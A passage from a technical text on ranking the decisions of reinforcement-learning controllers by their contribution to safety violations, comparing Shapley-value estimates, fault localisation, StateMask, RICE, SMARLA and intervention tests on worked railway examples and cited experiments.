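| Rollouts per value | Orders | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 906 | 1,812 |
| 10 | 111 | 2,220 |
| 100 | 32 | 6,400 |

The best number of rollouts per value, r, changes if each new order requires a fixed amount of extra computation, for example to work out how the two coalitions should act. If this takes as much computation as c rollouts, the best choice is r = √(cτ² / (2σ²)). For s2 with c = 50, that is about 32 rollouts per value.

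Using the same random numbers for both coalitions reduces the noise further. A run that never reaches s2 then has the same outcome whether or not s2 has joined, unless its joining changes what the coalition does elsewhere. In the railway, this reduces the number of rollouts from 1,812 to about 1,250. The average difference stays the same, so it doesn't matter here that replaying random numbers can't establish what would have happened in a particular accident, as the example with the two motors showed.

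Two common uses of rollouts introduce errors that sampling more orders cannot remove. One is choosing the coalition's best action and estimating its value from the same rollouts. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, and the program tries each ten times and keeps the higher success rate. That rate averages 0.59 instead of 0.5, because the program tends to pick whichever action was lucky. Fresh rollouts for the chosen action remove this overestimate, but they may still underestimate v(C) if the program picked an inferior action.

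The other case is using a threshold to turn estimated probabilities into success or failure, which makes bisection possible again. A single rollout per value is useless here because its result is always 0 or 1. Even for a coalition whose true value is 0.02 above the threshold, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a correct classification with 95% confidence only after about 3,700 rollouts. With 1,000 states, bisection makes up to ten such classifications per order, and one error can send the search into the wrong half and credit the wrong state.

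## Ranking the decisions of neural policies from test runs

With a policy-following value function, even an estimate from rollouts requires finding the best actions for each coalition, which is often impractical for a neural policy that drives a simulated car or plays a video game. Test-based methods instead run the policy, replace some of its decisions with simple substitutes, and compare the outcomes. They need a simulator and the policy's actions, but no list of states. However, their scores lack some properties that exact scores have by definition.

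### Fault localisation for policies

Programmers use a similar method, *spectrum-based fault localisation*, to find the faulty lines of a program. They run the program on many tests and record which lines each test executes. A line is suspicious if failing tests execute it more often than passing tests do. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to policies in *Ranking Policy Decisions*. They suspected that only a few of a policy's decisions are better than a simple default action.

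The engineer first chooses

- a *pass condition*, such as "the train has no accident" or "the run earns at least 200 points",
- a *default action*, such as repeating the previous action or picking one at random,
- a *mutation rate* μ, the probability of replacing a decision, and
- an *abstraction* that merges similar states, for example by rounding their coordinates.

The program then works as follows:

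1. Start a run of the policy.
2. When the run first reaches an abstract state, replace the policy's decision there with the default action with probability μ. Otherwise, keep the policy's decision.
3. If the run returns to that abstract state, make the same choice between policy and default as before.
4. At the end of the run, record whether it passed or failed.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until the test suite is large enough.
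6. For each abstract state, sort the runs that visited it into four groups and count them.
7. Turn the four counts into a score, and rank the states from the highest score to the lowest.

The four counts are a_ep and a_ef, for runs that kept the policy's decision and passed or failed, and a_np and a_nf, for runs that replaced it and passed or failed. One of the scoring formulas is Ochiai's, which comes from a 1957 study of fish found around Japan:

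Ochiai(s) = a_ef / √((a_ef + a_nf) · (a_ef + a_ep)).

The score for the decision at state s is calculated only from runs that visited s. It is the geometric mean of two shares, which are the share of failing runs that kept the decision and, among all runs that kept the decision, the share that failed.

The abstraction has to suit the default action. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, Pouget and colleagues merged mirror-image states. They point out that merging them would be wrong if the default were "move right", because that action helps when the pole leans right and hurts when it leans left.

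### A ranking from 1,000 runs

Suppose the railway controller sends every train from s1 to s2 and then onto the unfinished line, although it would set s3 correctly. The default action is the other setting of each switch, and the mutation rate is 0.2. The unfinished line now has a switch, w, added to show a weakness of the formula. Both of its tracks lead to the accident. The counts below are invented, but they match the proportions expected in 1,000 runs.

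| State | a_ep | a_ef | a_np | a_nf | Ochiai as printed | Ochiai with passes and failures swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 160 | 640 | 160 | 40 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| s2 | 0 | 640 | 160 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s3 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 544 | 0 | 136 | 0.89 | undefined |

For example, the printed formula gives 640 / √(680 · 800) ≈ 0.87 for s1. The formula ranks the states s2, w, s1, s3, so the decision that causes the accidents comes first.

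As printed, the paper's formula and counts give high scores to decisions that accompany failures. The text, however, describes the top-ranked decisions as the most important for success, and the experiments keep those decisions while replacing the others. The description and the experiments make sense only if passes and failures swap roles, as in the last column, where s3 comes first and s2 comes after s1. The pass condition can also reverse the order. In an appendix example, the condition is "was there a crash?", so a run that crashes counts as a pass. An engineer should therefore check the direction of the ranking on a small case with a known fault.

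A more serious problem is w ranking second. No decision at w can prevent the accident, so its Shapley value is 0 under every value function in the earlier sections. Its Ochiai score is high because every run that reaches w fails, and most of those runs keep the policy's decision there. The Ochiai formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a state without influence scores 0. The scores also have no fixed total, and they depend on the mutation rate. For the same railway and controller, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the score of s1 from 0.87 to 0.64.

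The same counts support a better comparison, between the pass rate when a state's decision is replaced and the pass rate when it is kept. Because the program chooses at random which decisions to replace, this comparison is a randomised experiment for each state. At s1, 80% of runs pass when the decision is replaced and 20% when the policy's decision is kept. At w, both rates are 0, which is correct because the decision there has no effect.

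These differences in pass rates are directly related to the exact scores. At a mutation rate of 1/2, every set of replacements is equally likely, and the difference multiplied by the share of runs that visit the state estimates the state's Banzhaf value in a game where coalition members take the default action. Averaging this product over all mutation rates from 0 to 1 gives the state's Shapley value in the same game. This follows from the definitions, though Pouget and colleagues do not use it.

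In the example, both values are 0 for s1, 1/2 for s2, −1/2 for s3 and 0 for w. The policy-following Shapley values of s1, s2 and s3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The score of s1 falls from 1/2 to 0 because sending the train to s3 helps only if s3 keeps its trained setting, and the default at s3 is wrong. As with all fixed substitutes, the scores depend on the action chosen as the default.

### Results for pruned policies

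Pouget and colleagues tested their ranking on CartPole, a grid world called MiniGrid, and 23 Atari games. They used 5,000 runs each for CartPole and MiniGrid. For the Atari games, the paper gives both 500 and 1,000 as the number of runs. Computing a ranking took about 10 to 36 minutes.

Exact rankings were infeasible, so the evaluation used *pruned* policies, which keep the original decisions in the top-ranked states and repeat the previous action everywhere else. The next table shows how much of the original policy a pruned policy had to keep to reach 90% of the original performance. "Random" refers to a random ranking.

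| Environment | States kept, fault localisation | States kept, random | Steps following the policy, fault localisation | Steps following the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
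| River Raid | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The ranking is clearly informative, since it needs far fewer states than a random order in most environments. It is less impressive when measured by the share of steps. In 13 of the 17 Atari games where the pruned policy regained 90% of the original's performance, it still followed the original in more than 80% of its steps. Most of the discarded decisions were therefore in states that the policy rarely visits. A second baseline, which ranks states by how often runs visit them, also seemed to do well by the share of states but did much worse by the share of steps.

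In the other six games, the pruned policy never regained 90% of the original performance. In Boxing, it recovered only 30%, because three quarters of the states it visited had not occurred in the test suite and it took the default action in them. Better abstractions can help. For Breakout, replacing the generic image reduction with the coordinates of the ball and paddle lowered the share of steps from 54% to 41%.

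Two choices favour the method. Pouget and colleagues combined four formulas and reported whichever did best at each point, which requires evaluating all four rankings first. Their choice of default action also helped, although they concluded that it did not matter. With random actions as the default, the share of steps needed to regain 90% rose from 22% to 61% in CartPole and from 54% to 95% in Breakout, and three games that had previously regained 90% no longer did.

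A further experiment compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one. Their actions matched about 80% of the time in the top tenth of the ranking but only about 64% overall. The poor policy had apparently learned the most important decisions first, and its mistakes were mainly in lower-ranked states. An importance ranking made from a good policy may therefore be a poor guide to another version's faults.

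### Changing one decision at a time

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the fault-localisation formula with an estimate of each decision's effect. Let V(a) be the expected total reward from the start of the run if the policy takes action a in state s at time t and acts as usual otherwise. The effect of the policy's action a is

C(s, a) = V(a) − average of V(a′) over random actions a′.

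A positive effect means the decision is better than a random one, and a negative effect means it is worse. For a safety specification, the reward can be 1 if the run is safe and 0 otherwise.

In the 1,000-run example, the policy's own decisions always lead to an accident. A random setting at s1 or s2 would save half the trains, so the policy's decision at each of these states has effect −0.5. The decisions at s3 and w have effect 0, since the policy never reaches s3 and no setting at w prevents the accident. Here, the method finds the same two states as the policy-following Shapley value and avoids the error that Ochiai's formula makes at w.

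Comparing decisions with random actions is less informative for the randomising controller with an accident probability of 0.15. At s1, this controller already chooses between the routes with equal probability, so a random action changes nothing and the effect is 0. Random settings at s2 and s3 would raise the accident probability to 0.30 and 0.35, so those decisions have effects of 0.15 and 0.20. The ranking shows which decisions are better than chance, but it does not show which could improve, such as the decision at s1, where sending all trains to s3 would be better.

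The larger loss is that the causal effect ignores combinations of decisions. In the earlier example where the controller passes two red signals, the violation still happens if only one decision is replaced, so both have effect 0. The Shapley value gives each a score of 1/2 because it also considers replacing both. The causal effect therefore has the same weakness as the but-for test, and the effects may not add up to the avoidable risk.

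McNamee and Chockler tested the method on 20 MiniGrid environments in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Overall, pruned policies performed about as well as those from fault localisation. They regarded the work as preliminary and argued that the method's advantage was a more direct interpretation. They suggested that later methods could account for combinations of actions.

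### Gaps between action values

Many reinforcement-learning agents already estimate how good each action is. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. A state then seems critical if its actions have very different Q-values. One can subtract the worst value from the best, or use the *lazy gap*, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, included as a baseline:

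gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions.

This takes almost no extra computation because it needs no extra runs. But both versions depend on the list of actions. A car can leave the road almost anywhere, so the gap between its best and worst actions is large almost everywhere. Averaging over the actions reduces this effect, but then adding several similar bad actions to the list widens the gap.

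The gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions may not reflect how much a decision matters to a safety specification either. For example, suppose a freight controller earns 100 points for collecting its wagons and 0 for leaving them behind, and both choices are safe. Later, it earns 11 points for passing a red signal and 10 for waiting. The gap is 100 for the first decision and 1 for the second, but only the second affects whether the train obeys the signal. Passing the signal also has the higher Q-value, even though it is unsafe. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of a self-driving car that learns to speed because arriving early earns more reward.

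Training a separate estimate of the violation probability removes this mismatch. For the randomising railway controller, the gaps in violation probability are then 0.1 at s1 and 1 at both s2 and s3. The controller makes twice as many mistakes at s2 as at s3, but the gaps still don't reflect this, because they compare the available actions regardless of how often the policy picks the bad one. Rieder and colleagues' classification of safe and critical states has the same limitation, although it uses violation probabilities directly.

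Ranking decisions by value gap therefore does not reflect the policy's actual failures or account for combinations of decisions. If a network estimates the Q-values, they may also be wrong in the same states where the policy makes mistakes.

### Predicting the reward from recorded runs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, ranked time steps without disturbing any decisions. Their model learns to predict the final reward from recorded runs and has three parts:

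1. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, summarises each step and the run as a whole.
2. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of how similar inputs lead to similar outputs, captures correlations between steps and between runs.
3. A linear regression combines the results into a predicted reward. The size of each step's coefficient is its importance.

In the basic version, the coefficients are the same for every run, so each one belongs to a time step rather than a state. In the railway, the second step would have the same coefficient whether the train was at s2 or s3. Guo and colleagues explain individual runs by adding steps that correlate strongly with the important ones, or by using a network to compute the coefficients for each run.

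To test whether the chosen steps mattered, they forced the agent to act randomly at 30 steps that their model ranked as important across many winning runs. In the game Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with at most 30 for the other methods. In two simulated contests between robots, the win rate fell by 35 and 43 points, only one or two points more than with the best alternative.

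With the model, a score is no longer guaranteed to reflect influence. No decision at w can prevent an accident, so reaching w predicts one perfectly, and a model that predicts well may give that step high importance even though the decision there doesn't matter. Recording more runs would only make this association more certain. Finding out whether a decision affects the outcome requires changing the decision and observing what happens.

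### Learning a mask

StateMask trains a second neural network, the *mask*, which in each state either keeps the policy's action or replaces it with a different random action. The mask is trained to keep the expected total reward as close as possible to that of the original policy while replacing at least a chosen share of the actions. A state is important if the mask is likely to keep the policy's action there.

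Cheng and colleagues evaluated StateMask on ten games. The disturbed policy's reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. They then let each method choose 10% of the steps in a run for random actions and measured the change in the win rate, in percentage points:

| Game | State value | Lazy gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.4 | −36.2 | −63.0 | −84.9 |
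| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −14.8 | −28.9 | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −33.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu | −18.6 | −25.2 | −0.3 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −77.3 | −72.0 | −70.0 | −83.0 |

"State value" ranks states by their expected reward rather than by a gap between actions. StateMask caused the largest loss in every game, though in Connect 4 and StarCraft II its lead was small compared with the variation between repeated experiments. EDGE's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass also differs greatly from the 35-point loss that Guo and colleagues reported for the same game with a different choice of steps, so such figures depend strongly on the set-up. In a survey of 41 people, 71% preferred StateMask's explanations when the agent was nearly optimal, and 59% did when it was weaker.

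For a failing controller, preserving the reward can hide a relevant decision. If arriving earns a reward of 1 and an accident earns 0, the controller from the 1,000-run example has an expected reward of 0. A mask can preserve this reward exactly by replacing the decisions at both s1 and s3, because the train then has its accident after s3 instead of s2. The mask marks s1 as unimportant, although changing the decision at s1 alone would have saved the train. Cheng and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that StateMask may miss important states whose effects on the reward cancel out.

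*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training of StateMask's mask. The mask is trained to maximise the disturbed policy's reward plus a small bonus for every action it replaces with a random one. This reduced training time by an average of 16.8%, and the explanations did about as well as StateMask's in tests. The simplification assumes that, in every state, random actions are on average no better than the policy's own action.

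A faulty decision can violate that assumption. In the railway, random settings at s1 and s2 raise the probability of arriving from 0 to 0.75, provided s3 keeps its trained setting. With a small bonus, the best mask therefore replaces the decisions at s1 and s2 and keeps the one at s3. The decision at s3 is correct, but the controller never gets to use it. The mask still marks it as important, and marks the cause of every accident as unimportant. The StateMask paper reports that maximising the reward directly made explanations for poorly trained policies less accurate, which fits this example.

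RICE's main purpose is to continue training from the states that the mask marks as important. In a driving simulator, this raised the reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when training continued from randomly chosen visited states. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the choice of states made little difference: the reward rose from 3,559 to 3,664 with the mask's states and to 3,649 with random ones. Cheng and colleagues also note that a policy may already act optimally in a critical state, so more training there may not help much.

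*StateMask* and *RICE* run the disturbed policy, whereas *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) masks parts of a recorded run. Its mask keeps as few states as possible while ensuring that a separate network can still predict the total reward. This identifies informative states, but, as in EDGE, they may have no influence on the reward. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to several agents that share information about masked states during training.

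None of these masks preserves the symmetry of the Shapley value, which gives interchangeable decisions equal scores. If either of two braking decisions is enough to stop a train in time, a mask can replace one and keep the other, which marks the first as unimportant and the second as critical. A second training run might reverse the two. An engineer can detect some of these cases by training several masks and comparing them.

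### From rewards to specifications

The ranking experiments above measured rewards or wins, but most of the methods can also use a temporal-logic specification, and this is straightforward for safety. In fault localisation, a run passes if it satisfies the specification. For causal effects and masks, the reward is 1 if the run satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise.

Büchi specifications are harder to test because a finite run usually can't settle them. If the policy, the environment and the default action are all deterministic and depend only on the current state, a run that revisits a state will repeat the same loop forever, so the program can stop there and check whether the loop satisfies the specification. In a random environment, the program has to use a time limit instead, so it tests a weaker requirement such as "at least one visit every 100 steps".

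Rare violations create another difficulty, because fault localisation works best when the numbers of passing and failing runs are similar. Pouget and colleagues achieved this by adjusting the reward that a run needed to pass, but a safety specification has no such threshold to adjust. The bridge policy from the earlier case study violates its specification with probability 0.0355, so 1,000 undisturbed runs would contain only about 36 failures. Raising the mutation rate with a poor default action would produce more failures, but the replacement actions would cause most of the added ones. The ranking would then show which good decisions prevent failures, and the few mistakes behind the original 36 would hardly affect it.

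A safer default action is better for finding mistakes. If the default is to brake, or to follow an older controller known to be cautious, and replacing a decision with it turns failure into success, this suggests that the original decision is worth correcting. The mutation rate should then be low enough that some runs still fail. The simulator must also be able to produce the failure, because a violation that never occurs in the test suite can't be attributed to any decision.

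### Attribution to input features

Explanations of reinforcement learning also commonly use Shapley values with input features, instead of states, as the players. For a train controller, the features might be the speed, the weight and a signal reading. These feature scores measure how much each input in a state contributed to the result being explained, rather than how much the decision in that state mattered, which is what a state score measures.

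*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) introduced a framework called SVERL, which assigns an agent's performance to features. Later work distinguishes three quantities. For a state s and a set C of known features, v(C) can be

- *behaviour*: the probability that the policy takes a given action when only the features in C are known,
- *outcome*: the expected reward from s if the policy sees only the features in C whenever it is in s, but sees everything elsewhere, or
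- *prediction*: the reward that an observer would predict from the features in C.

The three can differ sharply. Suppose that at switch w the controller chooses the left track with probability 1 when it sees a green signal, but with probability 0.2 when it doesn't know the signal. Its other input, the train's weight, has no effect. The signal's behaviour score is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the weight's is 0. Both inputs have an outcome score of 0 because both tracks lead to the accident. A large behaviour score therefore explains the choice of track but does not mean that choice was responsible for the accident.

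Outcome scores come closer to ranking decisions. A state's scores add up to the difference between the expected reward when all features are known and when none are. If no features are known, the policy uses its average behaviour across all states. The sum therefore measures the effect of replacing one state's decision with this average behaviour, much like McNamee and Chockler's comparison with random actions. It still ignores combinations of decisions in different states.

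*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) stresses that prediction scores show which features help estimate the reward, but not how those features affect the agent's behaviour or its actual reward.

Exact feature scores become too expensive for the same reason as exact state scores. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a neural network to output the scores for all states. Their method, FastSVERL, draws random sets of features and adjusts the network so that the scores in each set add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅). It then spreads any remaining error equally over all n features:

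corrected score of i = score of i + (v(N) − v(∅) − sum of all scores) / n.

The correction guarantees the right total for the values used in it, but individual scores may still be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the individual scores are exact if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, but training can't ensure this in practice. The correction can also give a small nonzero score to a feature that has no influence.

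The least-squares approach works for any cooperative game, so one could also use it to score states. One would train the network on the values of sampled coalitions of states. Obtaining those values would still take the most computation.

### Predicting failures without attributing them

A *violation predictor* estimates during a run how likely the run is to end in a failure. SMARLA does this for agents that learn Q-values and choose from a finite list of actions:

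1. Run the trained agent many times and label each run as safe or unsafe.
2. Merge states in which every action's Q-value falls into the same interval of width d.
3. Train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the label from the merged states in a run.
4. During operation, update the predicted probability of a violation at every step, and trigger a safety measure if it becomes too high.

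Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on three standard reinforcement-learning problems. They report that it predicted safety violations accurately and with few false alarms, about halfway through a run and before the violation occurred. That can leave time for an emergency brake or a human driver to intervene.

A warning does not show which decision should have been different. Suppose the unfinished line again contains switch w. For the randomising railway controller, an accident is certain at w but unlikely at s1, s2 and s3. A perfect predictor would therefore give its strongest warning at w, even though w is the only switch that cannot affect the outcome.

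Looking for the step where the predicted risk rises most is more informative, but the rise may be due to chance rather than the controller's decision. For example, if the mechanism at s1 sticks and a train bound for s3 rolls on to s2, the risk increases even though the controller chose the safer route. Attributing an increase to the decision requires comparing the risk after the chosen action with the risk after another action at s1.

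The merging step can also hide a fault. SMARLA treats states as similar if the agent assigns them similar Q-values, which keeps the predictor small and works for any type of input. But if the agent wrongly values s2 as highly as s3, the two switches merge into one, and the predictor can no longer use Q-values to distinguish the dangerous route from the safer one.

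## Checking a ranking and using it for repair

A ranking from sampling or test runs can contain errors, and even an exact ranking can be a poor guide to repair. An engineer can check a ranking by repairing the controller's decisions in the top-ranked states and measuring how much safer the controller becomes.

### The intervention test

1. Choose a number k and take the k states with the highest scores.
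2. Replace the policy's decisions in these states with safe ones, and leave all other decisions as trained.
3. Recompute the probability of a violation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many random sets of k states, and for the k states that the policy visits most often.

The ranking passes if repairing its top k states lowers the probability more than the alternatives do. For the randomising railway controller with an accident probability of 0.15, the results are:

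| Repaired switches | Accident probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.15 |
| s1 | 0.10 |
| s2 | 0.05 |
| s3 | 0.10 |
| any two | 0 |

The policy-following Shapley values rank s2 first, and repairing it leaves a probability of 0.05. Repairing one random switch leaves 0.083 on average, and repairing s1, the most visited switch because every train passes it, leaves 0.10. The ranking therefore passes the test for k = 1. The test is uninformative for k = 2 because repairing any two switches removes the whole risk.

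Even the result for k = 1 is weak evidence, since a random ranking would put s2 first one time in three. Larger models allow a stricter test. If the top k states do better than all 99 random sets, a random ranking would match that result at most 1% of the time. The random sets should come from states that the policy reaches. In the bridge study, the policy reaches only 18% of the full model's states, and repairing states it never enters changes nothing, so almost any ranking would beat a random set drawn from the full model.

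The safe decision in one state can depend on which other states the engineer repairs. If s1 is the only repaired switch, it should send all trains to s3. If the engineer also repairs s2, s1 should send them to s2. If s1 still sent them to s3, the accident probability would be 0.10, twice what it is when only s2 is repaired. Step 2 therefore has to choose the best actions for all repaired states together. The remaining accident probability is then 1 − v_π(C), where C is the set of repaired states.

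Without a model, the engineer has to estimate the probabilities from rollouts, and should use new runs rather than those that produced the ranking. Using the same random numbers for the original and repaired controllers reduces the number of runs needed. In the railway example, the reduction from 0.15 to 0.05 is twice its standard error after about 70 independent runs of each controller, but after only 36 pairs of runs with shared random numbers.

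*RetraQ* (2026), which trains a network to guide robot policies, uses a similar paired comparison for single decisions. It replays a run up to a chosen state, replaces the next few actions, and lets the unchanged policy finish. It compares only runs that branch from the same state, because a difference between runs from different states could be due to the states. The runs branch at two critical moments in plugging a connector into a socket on the robot, and at fixed steps in simulation, rather than at states chosen by a ranking.

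### When the top states duplicate each other

Suppose 10% of trains head for a closed track with two braking points, a and b. Braking at either one stops the train in time, but the controller brakes at neither. Another 4% head for a second closed track with one braking point, c, where the controller also doesn't brake. All other trains are safe, so the accident probability is 0.14.

In a random joining order, whichever of a and b joins first removes the whole risk of 0.10, and the other adds nothing. So a and b each score 0.05, and c scores 0.04.

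| Repaired braking points | Accident probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.14 |
| a or b | 0.04 |
| c | 0.10 |
| a and b | 0.04 |
| c and one of a and b | 0 |

The two top-scoring states are the worst pair to repair. Repairing them leaves a violation probability of 0.04, whereas repairing a random pair leaves 0.013 on average. The scores are exact, but they fail the intervention test for k = 2 because a Shapley value averages a state's contribution over coalitions and does not measure what the state adds to one particular repair.

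Triples have the same problem. If three interchangeable braking points share a risk of 0.15, each scores 0.05 and ranks above two separate points that score 0.04 and 0.03. Repairing the top three leaves a risk of 0.07, but repairing one of the three and both separate points removes all the risk.

Redundancy can also keep the best single repair from ranking first. If the first track had a third braking point, the three would score 0.033 each and c would rank first. Repairing c would leave 0.10, while repairing any one of the three braking points would leave 0.04.

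One remedy is to recompute the scores after each repair. Once a brakes correctly, b scores 0 and c still scores 0.04, so c comes next. Another is to choose the repair that brings the largest reduction on its own. This also solves the case with three braking points, but it fails when two decisions help only if both are repaired, as with the two red signals.

It is therefore safer to use the ranking as a shortlist and test small sets of states from it directly. A shortlist of 20 states contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A model checker that takes one second per set can test them all in about 22 minutes.

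### Planted faults, repeated runs and small models

An engineer can also test a ranking method on a known fault by taking a controller that meets the specification, overriding its decision in one state, and checking where that state ranks. The state need not come first. If a railway controller sends all trains to s2 and the engineer overrides only the setting there, s1 and s2 each score 1/2, because the setting at s1 could have sent the trains to s3. The scheduler in the laboratory model tied with the faulty centrifuge for the same reason. A fair criterion is that the overridden state ranks among the top few.

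A planted fault in a state that the controller never reaches should score 0 if it doesn't raise the violation probability. Single planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, since a neural network that misjudges one state often misjudges similar ones. The engineer should therefore also plant faults in groups of neighbouring states.

Repeating the calculation shows how stable a ranking is. If new random orders for the same policy give a different top ten, the sample is too small. With 1,000 states, two unrelated top-ten lists share 0.1 states on average. An overlap of three or four is therefore far more than chance would produce, but still too small to rely on for a repair. Retraining the policy with another random seed produces a new controller that may have other faults, so a changed ranking after retraining need not be an error.

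A ranking should also stay the same when the abstraction changes. If it doesn't, as when merging s2 and s3 reduced the score of s1 to 0, the coarser model may have lost a distinction that matters. The order of the states is a better basis for comparison than the size of their scores. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) cautions that responsibility values are relative to one game and are not meant to be compared across models, runs or types of responsibility.

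On small models, the engineer can compare an estimate with the exact scores. A disagreement may mean only that the two measure different things. For example, on the randomising controller, McNamee and Chockler's comparison with random actions identifies s1 as the weakest decision, while the policy-following Shapley value ranks s2 first. The small models should include redundant states and states that help only together, because rankings that agree on simple cases often differ on these.

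### Fidelity tests and their weaknesses

Research on explaining reinforcement learning uses a related test called *fidelity*. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as disturbing the policy in the states that an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far performance falls. A larger fall for the same number of states means higher fidelity. In the reverse test, researchers disturb the policy in the other states and expect little change. The pruned policies of Pouget and colleagues are a test of this second kind.

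These tests suit successful policies better than failing ones. If a controller causes an accident in every run, disturbing it can't make it less safe, and disturbing its worst decisions makes it safer. A test that counts only drops in performance would then find no critical states. To find the states that matter for safety, the engineer should measure how much the violation probability changes in either direction.

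Redundancy also affects fidelity tests. If a controller brakes correctly at both states a and b, disturbing either decision alone has no effect, so both can appear unimportant. In the dual form, an explanation can also score well simply by marking rarely visited states as uncritical. Comparing sets of states that account for the same share of the policy's steps avoids this.

The type of disturbance can also favour one method. StateMask's training and its fidelity test both replace actions with random ones. A second test that instead repeats the previous action, for example, would show how much StateMask's advantage depends on this match.

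Another check in the survey is to continue training from the states marked as critical and see whether the agent improves. This is closer to a repair, but it needs a comparison with training from random states. In RICE's experiment with the one-legged robot, training from random states worked almost as well as training from the chosen ones.

### Signs of a bad ranking

If many states receive nearly equal scores, the scoring method may be the cause. Optimistic scores for safety are always equal wherever they are positive, so they can't show whether a fault is concentrated. The model may also divide one fault among many similar states. If so, combining neighbouring states into blocks should give most of the score to a single block. If the scores remain nearly equal with a policy-following value function and larger blocks, the controller probably makes small mistakes in many places.

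High scores for states that the controller can't influence suggest that the method measures association. McNamee and Chockler describe the formulas of fault localisation as correlation-based, and Ochiai's formula gave a high score to switch w, where every setting leads to an accident. Such scores may also come from a block that contains another component's decisions. The engineer can check a suspicious state with the earlier test, which compares the highest and lowest probabilities of success achievable from that state. Baier, Klatt and colleagues have connected their tool to PMC-Vis, a browser-based viewer that lets the engineer filter states by score and see what the top ones have in common.

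If a state's score changes with the default action, it may reflect the quality of the default more than the quality of the policy, as the negative score of s1 did. The engineer can repeat the ranking with several defaults and trust only the states that stay near the top, or let the coalition choose its best actions.

A repair can also move violations elsewhere. When s1 sends every train to s3, accidents at s2 fall from 0.10 to 0, but those at s3 rise from 0.05 to 0.10. The total still falls by a third. With a deterministic controller that is unsafe at both switches, the same repair would only change where the accident happens. Recording where violations occur before and after a repair reveals such shifts.

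### Retraining on the states that matter

Once a ranking has passed these checks, an engineer can use it to decide where to retrain the controller, restrict its actions or repair it locally. Recent experiments with these three methods used other ways to locate the risky states, so they show what targeting can achieve but do not test attribution scores.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, retrained robot policies that learn by imitating an expert. Their measure, SCRIM, trains an adversary that adds small disturbances to the robot's actions, and a network Q whose output rises with the risk of failure. The criticality of a state s with expert action a is

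C(s) = max Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all disturbances δ within a fixed limit. This measures how much a small error could hurt, regardless of whether the policy makes that error. During retraining, each state's weight is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its standardised score and T controls how strongly training concentrates on the top states.

They also trained policies with weights from other rankings, using the same degree of concentration. The table gives success rates in per cent over 100 runs:

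| Source of the weights | Stacking cubes | Turning taps | Inserting pegs | Hammering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all states equal) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Distance to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Size of the action | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Variance of Q-values | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

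Weighting by distance reduced the average from 48.5% to 2%, so a poor ranking was much worse than no ranking. SCRIM did best overall but did not improve the result for pegs. Ciftci and colleagues attribute this to the policy already being accurate in the critical states. A score for avoidable failures might have revealed this in advance, but they did not test one.

On a real robot, success rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging up a roll of tape. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The gain for cubes is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance, while the gain for tape is about 2.7.

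Retraining can also damage decisions that were correct. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, trained safe policies on one grid world and then retrained them on another. In Frozen Lake, where an agent must avoid holes in the ice, they measured how safe the retrained policies still were on the first map:

| Retraining method | Critical states with a safe action | Runs without a violation |
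|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the second map. The first row shows that losing a few decisions can ruin most runs if the policy depends on them.

SafeAdapt computes a range for each network weight such that every network with weights in these ranges acts safely in all critical states. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit. The proof uses the condition that the network gives a state's m safe actions a total probability above m/(m + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1), and all unsafe actions together have less than that, so the network's most probable action is safe.

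The method takes its critical states from a list of actions that can lead to a violation in the next step, and does not use attribution. It also requires a finite model and a policy that is already safe in all the critical states. To repair a faulty controller, an engineer could apply the same condition only to the states where the controller's decisions are already correct, and use a ranking to choose what to retrain. The guarantee would then cover only the protected decisions.

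### Restricting actions

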